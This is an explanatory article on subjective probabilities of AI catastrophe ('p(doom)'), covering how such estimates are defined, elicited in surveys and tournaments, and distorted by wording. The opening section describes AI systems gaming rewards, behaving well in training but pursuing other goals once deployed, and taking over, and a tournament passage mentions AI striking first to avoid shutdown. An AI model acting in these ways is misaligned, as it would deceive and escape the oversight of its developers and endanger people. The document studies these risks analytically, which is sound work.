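# Subjective probabilities of AI catastrophe: how they are obtained and how they are used in decisions

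## What a probability of AI catastrophe means

A probability of AI catastrophe is a number for how likely someone thinks it is that advanced artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity or permanently take away its control over its own future. It is informally called p(doom), after the mathematical notation for the probability of an event. The term dates to online discussions around 2009, and newspapers took it up in 2023. AI developers, AI researchers and professional forecasters all give such numbers, which vary widely. The paper *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists 0% for the AI scientist Yann LeCun, about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who pioneered neural networks, and almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley.

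Much of the worry concerns misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misalignment from misuse, where a person deliberately does harm with a system that works as designed, and from damage that builds up as economies and governments come to depend on AI. Misalignment can arise when developers reward a system for a measurable result and it finds a way to score well that defeats their purpose. A system might also behave well in training, then pursue different goals once it is in use and capable enough to do so. In a takeover, AI systems gain lasting control against the will of humans. This would not necessarily kill everyone, and AI could also kill a great many people without taking over, for instance in a war fought with weapons it helped design.

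### Probability without past cases

Many everyday probabilities come from counting. An insurer who puts a house's chance of burning down this year at 1 in 300 has looked at how often many other houses burned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* defines the simplest frequency view as the view that a probability is the share of actual cases in some group that have the feature in question. On this view, a coin tossed exactly once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, even if the coin is fair, and a coin that is never tossed has no probability of heads. Humanity has not yet encountered AI more capable than itself, so on this view there is also no probability that such an encounter ends in catastrophe.

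An estimate based on counting similar cases depends on which cases count as similar. No new technology has wiped out its inventors, but many species did badly after meeting a more capable competitor. The same problem affects ordinary questions such as a man's chance of reaching 80, which depends on whether one counts men, non-smokers or philosophy professors, although for those questions the counts exist. Richard von Mises, who developed one version of the frequency view, held that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning for a single person, and on that view p(doom) has no meaning either.

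The alternative is to treat a probability as a degree of belief, called a subjective probability, and to measure it by a price. The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed this approach in the 1920s and 1930s. For example, a ticket might pay $1 if some event happens and nothing if it does not. If a person is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at 10 cents, her subjective probability for the event is 0.1, or 10%. Her odds, the ratio of the chance that it happens to the chance that it does not, are 1 to 9. The ticket's expected value is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. This is 0.1 × $1 + 0.9 × $0, or 10 cents, so by her reckoning neither the buyer nor the seller has an advantage at that price.

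These prices can be inconsistent. Suppose she would pay 10 cents for a ticket on "AI permanently disempowers humanity by 2040" but would sell a ticket on the same event "by 2060" for 7 cents. A bookmaker sells her the first ticket and buys the second from her, which leaves her 3 cents down. If disempowerment comes by 2040, both tickets pay and the payments cancel. If it comes between 2040 and 2060, she owes a dollar and collects nothing. If it has not come by 2060, neither ticket pays, so she loses at least 3 cents in every case.

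A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and philosophers call a person's degrees of belief coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, anyone whose betting prices break the rules of probability is open to a Dutch book, while anyone who follows the rules is safe, given some restrictions on the bets. A person can refuse to bet, though, and may never be offered such bets. Ramsey instead objected that someone with incoherent beliefs would choose differently depending on how another person worded the same options.

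Bets are an awkward way to measure a person's probability that the world will end, because she could not enjoy the winnings if it did. The usual solution is to ask what price she would consider fair for such a bet, whether or not she would make it. She may not have one exact price in mind. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, warned in 2023 that readers should treat his figures as having half a significant digit, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another.

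LeCun's figure and Yudkowsky's can both be coherent, because the rules of probability constrain how one person's numbers fit together but barely constrain which numbers that person starts from. A researcher who asks many people therefore gets a wide spread of answers and has to summarize it. The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by how many there are. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, the median is 5% and the mean is 20%.

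### What p(doom) leaves open

Someone who asks for another person's p(doom) has not specified which event counts, by when, or on what assumptions.

The usual scholarly term for the event is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's somewhat broader definition, which covers the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. The word "premature" is needed because, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the human species will eventually die out anyway. Bostrom's second clause includes futures in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, under AI systems that they can never remove.

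Forecasting researchers prefer events that a referee could recognize. The economist Ezra Karger, who helped run a large tournament on such risks, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that it had separate questions about extinction and about "catastrophe", the death of at least a tenth of the world's people within five years. The tournament counted a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction, according to *The Extinction Tournament*. That essay also notes that the Black Death killed about a fifth of humanity but would not qualify as a catastrophe because it took decades. Grey and Segerie also set the threshold for a catastrophe near 10% of the world's population, but they count people affected, a much easier threshold to reach than people killed, and they reserve the word for disasters from which humanity can recover.

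These definitions only partly overlap. A permanent AI takeover that killed no one would be an existential catastrophe but would not count under either tournament question. An AI-designed virus that killed 15% of humanity in a year would be a catastrophe under the tournament's definition, but it would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt.

The definition of the event may also specify its cause. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a reply to a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, defines p(doom) as the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and puts it at 2.6%. It gives a separate estimate of about 8% for people using AI to bring about the same result. A reader who takes doom to mean anything terrible involving AI would add the two and get about four times the stated p(doom).

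What a figure means also depends on its deadline. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI developer Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Hinton has given 10 to 20% over a few decades, which he calls a gut feeling, according to International Business Times' *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement*. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, but over thirty years it is about 0.3% a year. Hinton does not seem to hold firmly to the longer period. In the week of Hubinger's statement he told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence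 Could Kill Humans*. Other people give no deadline, or count from the arrival of powerful AI, which may never happen.

Some forecasts of catastrophe are conditional, meaning they give a probability assuming that something else happens first. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would almost certainly end human life if developers built it with today's methods. When an interviewer asked Soares in 2026 whether humanity had less than ten years left, he put the chance at more than 50%, as Gioino reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (2026). The two forecasts are consistent because the second allows for slow progress or a halt, and Soares does not regard the outcome as inevitable.

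A probability can also gain conditions when people repeat it. Hubinger stated his 10% without conditions, but *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reported it as the chance of AI killing all humans "without proper safeguards". Someone who expects proper safeguards could accept the second claim and still think the actual danger is small.

Christiano's estimates illustrate most of these ambiguities. *The Economics of p(doom)* puts him at about 50%. The headline of an article by Al-Sibai, *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, gives 20%, while the article quotes him as saying 10 to 20% for a takeover in which many or most humans die. The 50% and 20% figures reflect different outcomes, not a change of mind. In 2023 he gave 22% to an AI takeover, 20% to most humans dying within ten years of AI powerful enough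 to make human labor obsolete, and 46% to humanity having irreversibly spoiled its future within those ten years, through takeover or another route such as a lasting dystopia.

### One set of beliefs, four figures

One person can be accurately quoted as giving very different probabilities of AI catastrophe. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as a person, will arrive by 2050. If it does, she thinks there is a 10% chance that humanity will be permanently disempowered, and if that happens, a 25% chance that the disempowerment will include extinction. She could be quoted as giving 10% for disempowerment if human-level AI arrives by 2050, 6% for AI arriving by then and disempowering humanity, or 1.5% for AI arriving by then and causing extinction.

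| | If human-level AI arrives by 2050 | Whether or not it arrives by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent disempowerment, with or without extinction | 10% | 0.6 × 10% = 6% |
| Extinction | 0.25 × 10% = 2.5% | 0.6 × 2.5% = 1.5% |

Any of the four probabilities could appear in print as her p(doom), and the largest is nearly seven times the smallest. The left-hand column gives her prices for betting tickets that are refunded if human-level AI has not arrived by 2050, and the right-hand column gives her prices for tickets with no such refund.

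The right-hand figures count only danger from AI that arrives by 2050. If she also thinks human-level AI will almost certainly come eventually and be just as dangerous when it does, her p(doom) without a deadline is close to 10%. Nobody can infer her beliefs from the 6% alone, because different beliefs can produce the same figure. Another person might think human-level AI by 2050 is unlikely, at 10%, but disempowerment is probable if it comes, at 60%. He also gets 6%, but news of a breakthrough would alarm him far more.

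### Forecasts and choices

A forecast of what will happen includes a guess about what people will do. Christiano said explicitly that his figures account for humanity's efforts to prevent the worst outcomes. Such a forecast is the wrong input for someone deciding whether to make one of those efforts, because they need to know the risk under each action they could take.

Suppose a government is weighing a treaty to slow AI development. One adviser thinks the treaty has a 50% chance of being adopted. She puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 2% with it and 10% without it, so her overall forecast is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10%, or 6%. A second adviser puts the risk at 6% either way. Their forecasts are the same, but they disagree about whether the treaty would reduce the risk by eight percentage points or not at all. If ministers consider a 6% risk tolerable and drop the treaty, the first adviser's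 forecast rises to 10%.

A conditional forecast is closer to what the government needs, but it can also mislead. Suppose countries would agree to slow down only after a frightening accident. The probability of catastrophe given that they slow down might then be high, because the agreement would be a sign that the danger was real. That would not mean that slowing down is dangerous, or that a government that chose to slow down today, without such an accident, would face the same high risk. The government needs to know the risk if it acts under present conditions.

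The alternatives are hard even to describe precisely enough to attach numbers to them. Christiano put the chance that human-built AI systems take over at 15% as things were going, and at about 50% if nobody tried to avoid it. He was uneasy about the second figure because a company that fixes a misbehaving product is already making some effort, and he doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent scenario.

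## Surveys, and how the wording of a question changes the answer

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016. The survey is the source of the often-quoted figure that the median AI researcher sees a 5% chance of advanced AI causing human extinction or something comparably bad.

For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published the year before at six leading venues for AI research, five conferences and a journal. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066. About 1,600 of the emails bounced, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people (15%) responded.

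The team first tested whether payment would raise the response rate for its survey, which took about 16 minutes. It offered about a thousand researchers $50, or the same sum to charity, and offered another thousand nothing. Many more of the paid group responded, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including those it had first asked to respond for free. Payment also improves the sample by attracting people who have no particular interest in the subject.

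### Three wordings of one question

Grace's team kept the survey short by giving each person a random selection of questions. Nearly everyone answered two that mentioned extinction. For one of these, respondents assumed that there would eventually be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

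For the other question, each person received one of three wordings at random. The general wording concerned the chance that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The loss-of-control wording concerned the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The hundred-year wording added a hundred-year deadline to the general one. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the mean answers in a preprint also called *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

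| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General wording | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss-of-control wording | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Hundred-year wording | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, out of five | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Researchers were assigned a wording at random, so the three groups should hold much the same views on average. The hundred-year deadline lowers the mean by about two percentage points, which makes sense. But the loss-of-control wording produced a mean 3.2 points higher than the general wording. This is incoherent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be likelier than all of them together. The gap is about 2.7 times the standard error, which measures how large a gap chance typically produces. In 2022, the median was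 also higher for the loss-of-control wording, at 10% compared with 5% for the general wording. Each researcher saw only one wording, so no individual was inconsistent. The loss-of-control wording may have raised the answers because a catastrophe is easier to imagine when the question names a cause.

The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% makes the effect look bigger than it is. The share of researchers who answered 10% or more was 47% on the general wording and 51% on the loss-of-control wording. Because people tend to give round percentages, and few choose 7% or 8%, the median jumped from 5% to 10% when that share passed one half.

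The bottom row of the table is harder to reconcile with the others. Researchers gave an "extremely bad" outcome a mean probability of 9%, against about 16.6% across the three wordings combined, although largely the same people answered both. The 9% should if anything have been the higher figure, because "extremely bad" is at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment and the researchers were assuming that very capable machines would exist. Part of the reason may be that they had to leave room for four other outcomes, whereas a person who considers extinction on its own is not reminded of the alternatives.

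AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of the 2024 survey. The team collected the answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, according to a Czech news report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. About a tenth of the people contacted replied. Among the 1,489 answers on extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, the median was 10% and the mean 18%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and a quarter at or above 25%, and doubts that outsiders can defer to a field that disagrees this much.

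The median doubled after 2023, while the mean rose by less than two points. In 2023, 47% of researchers had already answered 10% or more to the general wording, so a small change in opinion would have been enough to double the median.

Surveys have also asked researchers how fast they want AI to progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of respondents favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In Grace's 2023 survey, only 35% preferred slower progress, but her team asked which speed would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future and did not offer stopping as an option.

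### Who answers, and what they have in mind

In 2023, 85% of the people Grace's team contacted did not respond. If their views differ from those of the people who did, the results have non-response bias, which a larger sample would not correct. Suppose that only 30% of the people contacted would put the risk at 10% or more, but that they were twice as likely as the rest to reply. They would then make up 46% of respondents, almost exactly the share the team found with the general wording.

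Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the subject of extinction did not affect who responded. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most people would not have known that the survey covered extinction. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything. They could have seen at most three pages, and extinction came up only on the third. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

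Her best evidence comes from people with little interest in the subject. Respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, meaning the topic had come up in conversation a few times at most, also gave a median of 5%. Someone who barely thinks about a danger is unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because of it, so an influx of worried researchers cannot explain the 5%.

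Skeptics might still have declined to take the survey. In 2024 the team asked those who declined for their reasons. Only twelve answered, and two of them said that one reason was to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Grace doubts that a tenth of non-respondents feel this way, and thinks it would matter little if they did. The arithmetic supports her second point. If a tenth of the non-respondents in 2023 had refused because they thought the risk was zero, and the rest resembled the respondents, these skeptics would have been 8.5% of everyone the team reached. The median for the whole group would then be at about the 45th percentile of the answers received, which is still 5%.

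The team also looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. Industry researchers, women and highly cited authors were each 30 to 40% less likely to respond than their comparison groups. This probably did not change the results much. Industry and academic researchers gave the same median, seniority made little difference, and women, who tended to expect less extreme outcomes, were only about a tenth of the field. People in Asia were also somewhat less likely to respond. Researchers who took their first degree there gave a median of 10%, so a fuller sample might have produced a higher figure. Grace accepts that some bias could remain, and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the answers change.

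Grace's team asked about disempowerment as well as extinction because it wanted to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. As a result, nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. Grace suspects that it may be a small part, because some respondents wrote in other outcomes and AI researchers often seem more worried about other things. She argues that the distinction does not matter for many purposes, but agrees that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" is misleading.

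Inconsistent answers are another common complaint. thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, describes the 2023 survey as "full of contradictions". The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. The answer format produced another contradiction. Some researchers gave probabilities for fixed years, which put the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence 34 years away. Others gave years for fixed probabilities, which put it 17 years away.

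Grace agrees that the individual forecasts are unreliable, since people who disagree so widely cannot all be nearly right. She replies that the average of many poor guesses can still be good, and that her team uses several wordings so that readers can see how much the wording matters. More modestly, she argues that even rough guesses are enough to disprove the claim people used to make that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction.

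Averaging answers only removes errors that differ from person to person. If a question's format pushes everyone in the same direction, asking more people only measures the distorted answer more precisely.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The largest known effect of question format comes from a study of the public. Karger and his colleagues surveyed 912 college graduates alongside their 2022 contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The graduates' median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

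In a follow-up, the researchers first showed people ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for a person being killed by lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming president of the United States. They then asked people to complete the phrase "1 in X" for each risk. The median for human extinction this century fell to 1 in 15 million, which is lower than the probability given for a newborn becoming president. The median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million. These medians are 750,000 and 600,000 times smaller than the earlier answers.

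Several things could have caused this. The examples may have worked as anchors, numbers that pull later answers toward them. The "1 in X" format may also have affected the answers, because people mostly see it used for rare events such as winning a lottery, whereas percentages usually describe things like elections. Someone who wants to say "possible, but very unlikely" might then write 1% in one format and 1 in a million in the other. People also tend to give percentages as whole numbers, so someone with a tiny risk in mind may settle on 1% as the smallest natural answer.

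Karger's team added the examples and changed the format at the same time, so the separate effect of each is unknown. A further experiment could distinguish them. One group would see the rare examples as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and answer in percentages. A second group would see only common examples, such as coins and dice, and answer "1 in X". Answers would fall sharply in the first group if the rare examples were responsible, and in the second if the format was. Asking for a number of chances in a million, without any examples, would test the effect of whole numbers.

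Grace gives several reasons to doubt that the researchers' 5% stands for a much smaller probability. Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and feels obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also answered 10%, 50% or more. If 5% meant almost nothing, those answers would be hard to interpret, and it would be odd if many people sincerely held high estimates while hardly anyone held one near 5%. She knows of only one observation of the effect, and it is not obvious that the lower answers are more accurate. Finally, people who think a lot about AI risk should have come across other rare dangers and lowered their estimates, but their median estimate is 9%, compared with 5% for other people.

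Her first two arguments are convincing about whole numbers but weaker about anchors and format, because they depend on a researcher having a figure in mind and misreporting it. A person without a figure has to make one up, and on a scale from 0 to 100, 5% may just be a way to say "unlikely but worth worrying about". The argument from people who have thought more about the subject avoids this problem, but Grace and colleagues point out that those people may have thought about it a lot because they were already worried. The researchers are more used to numbers than the public, so it would be surprising if a new format cut their answers by a factor of 600,000. But even a factor of 100 would turn 5% into 1 in 2,000.

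Answers given in words are no more reliable than answers given in numbers. In a Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a "moderate risk" that AI would lead to human extinction, including 17% who considered it "almost certain", according to Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*. People who answered "moderate" may have had 30% in mind, or 1 in 1,000, which is still a high probability for an outcome as severe as extinction.

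### Choosing whom to ask

The choice of respondents can matter as much as the wording. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who allowed publication of their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, and nine of them said 70% or more. The question covered all causes, not just AI, which would raise the answers, but its deadline would lower them. Respondents also interpreted the question in different ways. One did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Another put extinction alone below 10%.

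People who think AI is harmless rarely make a career of preventing AI catastrophes, so we should expect a high median from this group whatever the true risk. One critic added that the organizers had invited people partly for their shared outlook. The figure still has some value, since these people know the arguments well and some may have joined the field because the arguments are good. But the survey cannot show which respondents were already worried before they studied the question.

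Interviews with employees can also give an unrepresentative picture. SMARTmania reports that Palisade Research, a nonprofit, has published interviews with twelve current and former staff of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more. Palisade says the group is not representative. It found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety teams are overrepresented.

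*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard by Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both before and after the talk. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

Kestin and Soares used the general wording of the question from Grace's survey, to which AI researchers had given a median answer of 5%, but made two changes. They told people to assume that outsiders would do little to hold back AI companies, which makes the forecast conditional and probably raises the answers. They also replaced the blank for a number with seven ranges. The lowest was "under 5%", so someone who thought the risk was 1 in 30 million had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 4%. The middle range was 40–60%, a natural choice for people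 with no idea. These changes could each explain part of the gap between the two surveys' results, as could the two years between them and, above all, the kind of person who attends such a talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge all of these possibilities.

The ranges also make the talk's effect look larger than it was. The median moved up by one box, or 20 percentage points between midpoints, but the average change was about 6 points, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine moved up and none moved down. Of the ten who considered themselves experts, none moved up and two moved down, too few to mean much. Some people may also have felt pressure to give a higher answer after an hour with Soares.

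A survey that reports only numbers leaves out people who think no number is justified. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that AI would cause extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg said 60 to 80%, others said the risk was low, and a third group said too little is known to make an estimate. In Grace's 2023 survey, people with that last view could skip the three extinction wordings, but they had to give figures for the question about the five outcomes in order to continue.

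### Asking the machines

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the question in its general wording, five times each, and averaged each model's answers. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. For the 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Averaging explains only a little of this difference. The variation in each model's answers between runs suggests that single answers would have been about a quarter more spread out.

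Such close agreement is less impressive because the models did not reach their answers separately. Language models learn from much the same text, which includes Grace's surveys and a great deal of commentary on them. Developers then train the models further to answer in acceptable ways, often with similar methods. When Kauk asked the models to explain their answers, 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. He concludes that the models' position is unlikely to be an independent judgment.

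By a standard formula, the average of *n* equally reliable estimates is only as informative as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, where *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two. For 241 models, that is about two independent estimates if the correlation is 0.5, and only about ten if it is 0.1. Nobody knows the real correlation, and it can't be inferred from the models' agreement, because they would agree just as closely if they were all wrong in the same way.

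Kauk found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model's estimate rose from 7% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Newer models' estimates were closer together than older models' estimates, but no higher. Letting a model reason for longer hardly changed its estimate, though it raised the upper end of the range the model gave as plausible. More capable models may give higher estimates because they draw partly on information about their own abilities, or because they have learned more of what people have written about AI risk. Kauk suggests testing this by keeping published estimates out of a model's training data and seeing whether it still gives similar answers.

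## Tournaments and panels that make forecasters explain and argue

A survey like Grace's takes about 15 minutes, and respondents don't have to defend their answers to anyone who disagrees. Some researchers instead have forecasters write down their reasons, read their opponents' reasons, compete for prizes and revise their answers. The written reasons show whether someone who says 5% has an argument or only wanted a number for "unlikely". Opponents can point out what a forecaster has missed, and repeated answers show whether anyone changed their mind.

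Forecasting tournaments usually motivate people by scoring their forecasts. If the question is who will win a foreign election, the organizers know within months who was right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that such tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies for the outcome are hard to find. Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock then helped run a tournament that tried to address these problems.

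### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Karger and Tetlock lead with Josh Rosenberg, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or climate change, or superforecasters, who are generalists with an outstanding record on questions that resolved within a year or two. Sources differ on the size of each group. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the same article counts 88 superforecasters among those who answered the AI questions. The two totals must therefore be swapped, which makes 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Only about 30 of the experts answered as specialists in AI.

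Karger told 80,000 Hours that the experts were a convenience sample. His team had approached laboratories, think tanks and its own contacts, and about 500 people applied. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a reader who quotes the full results in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Many members of the effective altruism movement consider AI a leading threat to humanity.

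The participants went through four stages. They first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and revised their answers. Next, the organizers merged teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw what other teams had concluded and could revise again. By the end, the participants had written more than five million words of explanation.

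Everyone answered the questions about extinction and mass death by 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions. The organizers set money aside to reward accurate short-term forecasts in 2024 and 2030. They used a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives honest answers the best expected score. Teammates also voted on who had written the most useful comments, and the winners received cash. Because a bonus in 2100 would come too late, the organizers paid people for predicting other participants' long-term forecasts. However, the headline results are people's own beliefs, for which they were not paid.

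| Median final forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| AI kills over 10% of people by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| AI kills over 10% of people by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |

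The experts gave higher numbers than the superforecasters on some questions but not others. Both groups put the chance of extinction from asteroids and other natural causes, for which there is a long physical record, at about 0.004%. They were also fairly close on how fast AI would improve. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, which the organizers defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. They disagreed much more about what such systems would do to the world. The experts gave a 25% chance that the global economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2 to 3%.

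Much of the argument was about how AI could kill everyone. Doubters wrote that millions of people live in remote places and hunting them down would take a lot of resources, that AI would have little reason to try, and that people would defend themselves. Others replied that AI could use engineered diseases or attack supply chains, that it might strike first to avoid being shut down, and that it would need to succeed only once.

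At the first stage, the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6% and the superforecasters put it at 0.5%. Their final figures were 3% and 0.38%, so the gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6. Karger puts little weight on this narrowing. The experts' figure was still eight times as high, and those who moved may have been reacting to the news. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts left, the median would have fallen without anyone changing their mind. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither side materially moved the other.

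The format may be partly to blame. Participants commenting on the institute's announcement recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. They also recalled working in teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, found some excellent and compared others to two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. In one kind of exchange, an expert would cite the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence, and the discussion would go no further.

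A follow-up survey asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labor cheaply arrives by 2070. On that assumption, the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. The superforecasters had also given 1% for extinction from all causes in the main tournament, and the follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, did not specify a cause. Hadshar compares the follow-up figure with their earlier 0.225% for extinction caused by AI and says their estimate more than quadrupled, but that increase may owe more to the wording than to the assumption about AI. Comparing the follow-up answers for 2100 and 2200 is more informative, because the wording was the same for both dates. For 2200, the superforecasters' median rose to 3% and the experts' only to 7%, which suggests that part of the disagreement is about timing.

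### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried experts

In *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander wondered whether a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, gave even a smart person enough time to absorb the case for worry. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results.

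The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the team expected to put the risk above 10%. The team began its search with suggestions from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Because the team picked people for their disagreement, the gap between the groups doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

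The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The team defined this as extinction, or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either fewer than a million people are alive or the world economy is smaller than $1 trillion a year. Like the tournament's definitions, this excludes a permanent AI takeover in which people survive and the economy still works. One concerned participant lowered their forecast because they had come to think that such a takeover was the more likely outcome.

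For eight weeks, the participants debated on a forum and met an opponent on a video call every two weeks, usually with a moderator. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' median probability of AI catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Persuasion explained little of even this small movement. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. Only one mentioned something that sounds like an opponent's point, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typo.

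### The search for a deciding question

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers should change people's forecasts for 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues give a hypothetical example of an ideal crux. Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it does not. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, which Alice thinks is 1% likely and Bob thinks is 44% likely. Once they know the answer in 2030, their forecasts of catastrophe will be almost the same.

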